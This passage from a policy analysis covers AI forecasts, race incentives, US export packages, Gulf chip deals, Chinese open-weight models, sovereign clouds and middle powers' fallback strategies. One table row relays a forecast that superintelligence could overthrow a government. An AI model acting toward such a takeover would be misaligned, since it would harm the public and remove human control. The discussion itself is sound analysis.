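The speed of AI progress is one assumption that people forecast directly, and in late 2026 their forecasts differed widely. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, announced on 13 November that he had changed his mind. Two weeks later he published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate that includes forecasts by Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the forecast of Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

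| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 | Expects it |
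| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Only Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast the same event, so the rows don't show a single disagreement. Erdil's two forecasts are compatible, because a median of 2040 means a 50 per cent chance of full automation by then, which can include a small chance that it comes very soon.

Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) attributes the change in this forecast largely to mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI research doesn't need much of this, because developers mainly want methods that make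 models better, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas therefore help a great deal.

But testing a new training method can take many chips for weeks, far more computing power than checking a proof. Erdil doubts that better AI would keep speeding up research by a large factor if computing power stayed fixed, and thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to make it likely within three years. This is probably the most important disagreement for national power, because the argument that a lead in AI lasts relies heavily on such a loop.

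These forecasts don't cover which country would gain. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an intelligence explosion would have a 30 per cent chance of giving the leading country a lasting advantage. Erdil's 20 per cent chance of an explosion before 2029 would then imply a 6 per cent chance of such an advantage. The lower end of Kokotajlo's forecast, 50 per cent, would imply 15 per cent. Someone who accepted Kokotajlo's date but thought rivals would quickly copy or sabotage the leader could arrive at a lower figure than the 6 per cent based on Erdil's forecast.

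No expert panel seems to have published a forecast of national power itself. Stanford HAI's chapter on public opinion draws on a survey called LEAP and covers jobs, trust and regulation. A panel could instead forecast how many months the best Chinese model will trail the best American one in December 2028, or whether Washington will cut off an ally's government again before then. Researchers could check these forecasts within a few years, unlike the results of a war game.

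### Public opinion

Much of the world sees China as the leading AI power, but majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam, and just over half of Americans, still choose the United States. These results come from a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, reported in *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026). If the country samples were about equal in size, each had some 1,200 respondents and a margin of error of about three percentage points, so Americans may be evenly split.

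In the tests described earlier, Chinese models were several months behind American ones. Respondents may be thinking of robots, low prices or how often China appears in the news, and few will have compared the best models. This kind of poll is a good measure of reputation but not of which country leads. According to The Next Web, the same poll found that people trust their own country's models most, followed by Japan's and then America's, while opinion on China was divided.

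In a survey of six EU countries by the polling firm Cluster17, 84 per cent of respondents did not trust American technology companies with their data, and 93 per cent did not trust Chinese ones (TechCentral.ie, *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data*, 2026). Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt (2026), in *Europe's Call for Greater Independence*, find that nearly three in four EU citizens want the EU to "go its own way" after decades of close cooperation with the United States, but that China has not benefited from this shift. In the EU's Digital Decade survey, 82 per cent wanted less dependence on foreign technology (The Brussels Times, *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, June 2026).

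Pollsters almost certainly questioned most of these people before the American order of 12 June, so the order can't have caused their distrust. The survey questions are also mostly about technology in general and rarely mention a drawback. In March, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026) reported that many Europeans liked the idea of replacing American services, but that the public was divided over whether it was realistic. Asking whether a hospital should use a European model that makes more mistakes would reveal more about what voters would accept.

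Officials' beliefs matter more than the public's, because officials decide whether to restrict exports or buy foreign models. There seem to be no recent surveys of officials or international relations scholars on whether AI determines national power. War games partly fill this gap, since players have to explain what they would recommend and why.

### Acting on the belief that AI decides power

Leaders who believe AI determines national power will behave differently, whether or not they are right. In RAND's mathematical model of a race to AGI, each state weighs the advantage it expects from being first against the risks it sees in going faster. A simplified version shows why mistaken beliefs matter.

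Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. A state that races alone gains B at the other's expense, and each state that races imposes a risk worth R on both. If both leaders believe B is 10 and R is 4, they expect these results for their own state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| Race | 6 | −8 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −8, though they would have done better if both had held back. In general, a state races if it believes that B is greater than R. If the true value of B were 2, two well-informed states would hold back.

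When both race, neither gains the advantage B, so each loses 8 whether B was really 10 or 2. The leaders could therefore still believe afterwards that they had no choice. The Cold War missile race had a similar problem. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which helped justify a large American build-up. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a few.

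In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose changing the incentives by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In the example, neither state would race if each could reduce the harm from its rival arriving first until B was below 4. This works only if leaders know about the improvement and believe it is real. Leaders could also come to take the risks more seriously, which would raise R. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty turns out to be necessary.

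States that can't win a race may hedge instead. Within a week of the June order, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) described calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, a centrist French presidential candidate, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. If these calls lead to spending, Europe will become less dependent on the United States, much as fears about relying on GPS led Europe to build Galileo. By withholding AI because it thinks AI is decisive, Washington may lose some of the influence that AI would have given it.

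A supplier can also gain influence when a government overestimates what it would lose in a cut-off. Before a cut-off happens, the government can only estimate the loss. If it thinks losing American models would cost $16 billion when the true figure is $8 billion, it may make concessions worth more than the models. The United Arab Emirates' large investment promise is therefore better evidence of how much its leaders value American AI than of how much power that AI will give them.

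## How countries share computing power and models, and what each arrangement leaves in foreign hands

The United Arab Emirates had to bargain with Washington for its chips. The United States now also markets AI abroad through a standing programme, while Chinese developers release their models' weights for free. Governments that receive this technology have their own plans, including national models and shared supercomputers. These arrangements differ greatly in what a foreign government could still take away, and the label "sovereign" is a poor guide to those differences.

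### American export packages

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the "full stack" of American AI. Groups of companies could propose packages between April and June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) required each package to include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

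GPPi, a Berlin think tank, reports in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) that American products must normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value in the program's export packages. The models must come from majority American-owned companies, and no package may include a Chinese open-weight model. A foreign "national champion" can supply the model or the hardware only by special exemption and only in its home country. France might therefore get a package with a model from Mistral, but American companies would supply most of what the model runs on.

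The department received 78 applications, which an official, David Fogel, said was three times as many as expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). However, GPPi cites a Politico report in which former officials said they had expected far more. On 16 November the department approved 33 packages and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "super intelligence"). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of these packages, with faster export reviews and priority for federal finance. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups behind these packages. Selection brings them government support but not a contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs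 Selected* (2026). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

The American AI exports programme may not change much. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using it to approve deals that companies would make anyway. The think tank IFP, which broadly supports the programme, calculates that American companies already accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025. The two federal lenders likely to finance exports have about $305 billion for all their projects, of every kind, over the next six years. That is about $51 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026.

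Government money could make more difference in countries where American companies are weak, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and IFP wants the programme to favour them. But large packages may not suit these countries. IFP mentions that a one-gigawatt data centre planned in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 has reportedly stalled.

A buyer of the package gets a working system without having to assemble one. But the ban on Chinese open-weight models excludes most of the best fallbacks. A buyer who wants protection against a cut-off will probably have to install and test a fallback model separately.

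### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the State Department's initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on, from minerals to chips. At a summit on 25 June 2026, the United States committed $50 million in aid and announced a platform to help AI supplies move between members. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands signed up, bringing the total to more than 20 countries (*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration that treats protecting these supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

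During the June summit, the Commerce Department's order still barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Germany and the Netherlands joined an AI partnership with the United States while the order applied to them, and joining did not get them an exemption. Membership may well help a country sell minerals or buy chips, but it did not protect against losing access to a model.

### Chips for the Gulf

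On 23 November the United States agreed to let Qatar buy up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to American-run data centres in Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and American officials will monitor compliance.

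If Qatar's 300,000 chips are as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, together they would equal about 1.2 million H100s. That would give a country of about three million people more than 40 per cent of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates for the whole of China. But if the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach the equivalent of about 135 million H100s by late 2028, and Qatar's chips will be less than 1 per cent of it. Qatar would have to keep buying chips to remain important, and each purchase would need American permission.

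The United Arab Emirates has a similar arrangement with a larger budget, spending $20 billion on Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with OpenAI. The investor Benaich (2025) notes that the project relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure, though its backers call it a sovereign capability.

Gulf data centres are also exposed to attack by Iran, even though it supplies nothing to them. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar in June 2025 and, as Clancy and Naugle describe, has since targeted data centres with drones. A large data centre is hard to hide, and an attacker can stop the chips by damaging the power supply or the cooling. If Qatar split its 300,000 chips equally among three sites, one successful strike could put a third of them out of use. Having an American operator may make a site a more attractive target, but it also gives Washington a reason to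 defend it.

### Chinese weights and Beijing's draft controls

For most countries, a Chinese model with published weights is the cheapest way to get a good model that no foreign government can switch off. China gains users, influence over technical standards and a reputation for generosity, but it gives up much of the revenue. It also gets almost no leverage from weights it has already released.

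On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

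China's draft rules cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or an API. This is nearly the reverse of Washington's order in June, which restricted the use of hosted models. A Chinese developer could keep serving foreigners from its own machines while the government stopped it from sending them the weights. If Beijing blocked the export of weights for its best models, foreign users would move from one of the safer forms of access to the least safe. The simpler licensing for open-source exports suggests that Beijing does not intend this yet, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

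A country that relies on Chinese open-weight models should therefore assume that it can keep the models it has downloaded, but not that the next one will be free. A model four months behind the frontier today would be about sixteen months behind after a year without updates. That gap would hardly affect some tasks, but it would probably weaken cyber defence.

### Whether exporting AI makes the United States stronger

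Supporters of spreading American technology say it earns money, sets standards, creates leverage and keeps China out. The Commerce Department values the Qatari chips at tens of billions of dollars. Stanford FSI's workshop summary *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the American lead gives Washington a limited and probably shrinking time to shape how AI spreads.

IFP prefers American-run cloud services to chip sales because subscription revenue would "align commercial success with long-term dependence on American infrastructure". A cloud operator can also check who its customers are, see roughly how much computing power they use and revoke their access, whereas a company that sells chips abroad can't monitor or control them after export. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has described the programme as sharing "a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". The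 same product can't fit both descriptions, because a buyer of sovereign AI wants to avoid the dependence that IFP recommends.

Keeping China out of foreign markets is a weaker argument for selling chips than for offering models. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so a country that Nvidia turned away could not buy 300,000 comparable chips from China. IFP thinks China could still win smaller customers by bundling a modest number of chips with other equipment. Chinese competition in models is already strong, but American packages have to compete with free downloads, and faster export licensing doesn't make American models cheaper.

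The arguments against exporting chips are that the United States gives up a scarce advantage, that chips leak to China, and that customers may become rivals. The first argument is not very convincing for Qatar. Its 300,000 chips are about 2.5 per cent of what Nvidia would make in two years at its 2026 rate, and American companies will run two-thirds of them. The argument would be more convincing if twenty countries had similar deals while American developers were short of chips.

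Leakage is more serious. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the computing power smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is larger than QAI's entire allotment. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell accuses the Commerce Department of failing to enforce its own controls. The department is responding partly by pressuring the countries that host the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. A host country can therefore lose access to future chips because of a private data centre's actions on its territory.

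Today 100,000 advanced chips are enough to train a leading model, so QAI could become a serious rival developer, though the experience of Britain, France and Japan suggests that this takes more than chips. On balance, exporting hosted services seems to increase American power as long as customers believe the service will continue. Selling chips to foreign-owned companies brings revenue but less control, and it makes more sense for close allies than for countries from which the chips may be diverted.

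### Sovereign products from American companies

Governments want independence, so American companies now sell products marketed as providing it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford report by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), examines the main offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. It concludes that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them.

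Nvidia sells complete data centres that it calls AI factories, some of which it can install in as little as 90 days. The report finds them in 25 countries, often with a national telephone company as the operator. Sales of sovereign AI reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. A country with such a data centre can run open-weight models under its own law, but it depends on Nvidia for new chips and on the American government for permission to buy them. American export controls caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

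Cloud companies let foreign customers choose how much control to leave with the vendor. In the simplest arrangement, the American company still owns and runs everything, but software keeps the data in the customer's country. Microsoft lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud, so Microsoft can't read the stored data. In another arrangement, a local company operates the cloud. Some vendors also sell disconnected clouds, which can run without a link to the vendor's own network. These sovereign clouds cost more than ordinary cloud services and are harder to run, but CIO Dive cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on them will rise by 35.6 per cent in 2026.

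In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), co-author James Landay compares changing the cloud provider behind a country's AI to changing cable companies, only much harder. Landay recommends that governments choose which dependencies to accept, and does not conclude that they should refuse these products.

Control over location and law is worth having even if the vendor is American, but it solves only some of the problems. Separate encryption keys and "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip is processing it, reduce what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. They do nothing about the chokepoint effect, because a company that can't read a ministry's data can still stop serving the ministry. Local storage offers even less protection, because the CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data they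 control in other countries. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities.

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. A court challenge might eventually restore a service, but the June order took effect within hours.

The Stanford report describes whom customers depend on, but not how long they could manage without that supplier. A disconnected cloud with an American model inside is still American technology, but if it would run for two years after a cut-off, the customer is far safer than with a service that could stop tomorrow. A data centre in Frankfurt that an American company operates from Seattle doesn't offer that protection. Before paying extra for a sovereign product, a government should ask the vendor to disconnect it for a week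 to see whether it keeps working.

### National models and Britain's £1.1 billion

Britain has published an AI sovereignty plan worth £1.1 billion (about $1.5 billion), including £750 million for a national supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. The biggest American cloud companies are spending more than 400 times as much on AI in a single year. By 2027, the plan's full budget might pay for one training run of a large frontier model.

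The plan looks much better as insurance against a cut-off. Britain can afford a good fallback for its government several times over, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of what it costs to run open-weight models at home. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting is quoted by SC Media UK as saying that domestic hosting and open-weight models can give a business "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" if the most capable models stay under foreign control. That seems right, and operational sovereignty would keep a tax ministry running if access were cut off.

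India is further along with national models. Its government rents out more than 38,000 AI chips to developers at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour, which is less than a dollar. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build an open model with 120 billion weights. Another publicly funded model, BharatGen, supports 22 Indian languages. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 has about three trillion weights, 25 times as many as Sarvam's, so India is evidently not trying to match the frontier with this programme. A smaller model that handles Marathi or Tamil well could be more useful to a district office than a more capable one that doesn't. But India's chips include Nvidia's and Google's, so the US government could slow the programme's next stage by refusing export licences.

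National models make the most sense where foreign developers have little reason to do the work, such as for smaller languages, or where a government needs to know exactly what went into the model. A general-purpose national model is harder to justify, because it will usually be worse than models anyone can download and will need the same foreign chips.

### Pooling money and chips

Countries can jointly buy computing power that they couldn't afford individually. The European Union has bought supercomputers jointly since 2018, and researchers and start-ups from across the bloc can apply to use them. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In 2025 the EU launched an initiative to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. CIO Dive reports that the EU followed this in June 2026 with a Technological Sovereignty Package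 meant to reduce reliance on American companies.

Pooling gives small countries access to machines too large for them to use fully on their own. It also replaces some dependence on the United States with dependence on neighbouring countries. A Portuguese ministry that runs its fallback system in Germany relies on German electricity and, in an emergency, on Germany's willingness to keep sharing its machines. That is probably a good exchange for Portugal, but the EU should decide who gets priority before a crisis in which everyone needs the same chips.

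Anton Leicht wants allied democracies to build frontier models together. In an interview with Reed, he puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia, which is a small sum if they believe that AI determines power. But it is less than a fifth of what the largest American cloud companies are spending, and the group would have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia. Washington could stop the project by withholding those chips, and would be most tempted to if the project was succeeding.

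García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, propose that countries other than the United States and China coordinate what each specialises in. All of these countries depend on one or both of the two powers, a position the paper calls the "N-2 problem". Coordination would be a less expensive kind of cooperation because the countries would not each pay for the same things. However, each government would have to trust the others to supply something it needs, and the arrangement would fail if every country wanted the same role, such as hosting data centres, and none would take on other necessary work, such as making cooling equipment.

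### Chokepoints and promises

A country can also protect its access by controlling something the supplier needs. Chatham House recommends that middle powers with industrial strengths specialise until they are indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

These chokepoints took decades to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Taiwan's began with investments in the early 1980s. A government that starts now may not have one before the most important years of AI development are over, and it can't know in advance which component will matter. Countries that already have a chokepoint should protect it, for example by keeping the company behind it from moving its most important work abroad.

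Counter-leverage is most useful when it secures a promise of access. Forethought's essay suggests that middle powers help the United States to beat China and ask for continued access to frontier AI in return, but concedes that such a bargain is hard to enforce. To illustrate the difficulty with invented figures, suppose Washington would gain $10 billion by breaking its promise. The other side then withholds chipmaking equipment, which costs the United States $1 billion in the first year, while its existing chips still work, and $6 billion a year after that. The United States is $9 billion ahead after one year and $3 billion ahead after two, and does not come out behind until the third, so a president with two years left in office might break the promise anyway.

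A guarantee is stronger if the customer gets something it can keep. It could ask for the right to run a licensed copy of the model at home, much as companies that buy important software sometimes have a third party hold the source code in case the seller goes out of business. The United States ended its formal control on model weights in November but could impose another. Developers would also worry about theft, though they might agree to license last year's model even if they wouldn't license this year's.

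### Large and small premiums

The table applies these choices to the earlier example of a country that produces $1,000 billion a year. It gives the country's gain over a year, in billions of dollars, with any cut-off on 1 January. The frontier model again adds $20 billion a year. An open-weight model adds $10 billion if the frontier premium is large and $19 billion if it is small. The country needs one month to switch to the open-weight model if it is prepared and nine months if it is not.

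| Choice | Large premium, no cut-off | Large premium, cut off | Small premium, no cut-off | Small premium, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, unprepared | 20 | 2.5 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Frontier model, tested fallback | 20 | 9.2 | 20 | 17.4 |
| Open-weight model only | 10 | 10 | 19 | 19 |

Excluding the cost of the fallback, the prepared country comes within $1.6 billion of the best result in every column. The country that uses only open weights can fall $10 billion short, and the unprepared country more than $14 billion. A government that can't tell which column describes its situation should therefore use the best foreign model and keep a tested fallback on chips it controls. This is consistent with *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which advises middle powers to compete on adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments.

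But if the premium is large and the cut-off is permanent, the fallback still leaves the country with $10 billion a year instead of $20 billion. Only a chokepoint or an enforceable promise can protect the other $10 billion.

Domestic computing power is useful whether the best models have a large or small advantage over free ones, because a country needs it to run open-weight models or a licensed copy of a closed model. But jointly building a frontier model is worthwhile only if that advantage is large and lasting. If free models stay four months behind the best, the allies would spend $500 billion to gain very little.

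The final table places each arrangement on the ladder of access. Guarantees and chokepoints, which are not on the ladder, can make it safer for a country to be on a low rung.

| Rung | Arrangement | Who has taken it up | Cost to the user | Main gain | What a foreign state can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Ordinary services, or clouds that an American company runs | Most countries | Fees, higher for sovereign versions | The best public models | The whole service, within days |
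| Licensed local copy | A closed model on a disconnected cloud | Some governments and large firms | Higher fees and local staff | A service that can outlast a cut-off | Updates, repairs and new chips |
| Open weights on domestic chips | A tested fallback, often in an AI factory | Britain could afford one from its £1.1bn plan | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a government | A model nobody can recall | The next model and new chips |
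| Open weights on pooled chips | Shared supercomputers | EU members | A share of the joint budget | Larger machines | New chips, and a neighbour's cooperation |
| Own models | National models | India | Subsidised chips and development | Local languages and control of content | New chips and access to teacher models |
| Own models | A joint frontier model | Nobody yet | About $500bn over four years | Possibly a frontier model | New chips |
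| Beside the ladder | A chokepoint | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea | Decades of investment | Leverage over the supplier | Foreign parts that the industry needs |
| Beside the ladder | A negotiated guarantee | Some European cloud customers, in a weak form | Concessions to the supplier | A better chance of keeping the best models | The promise itself |
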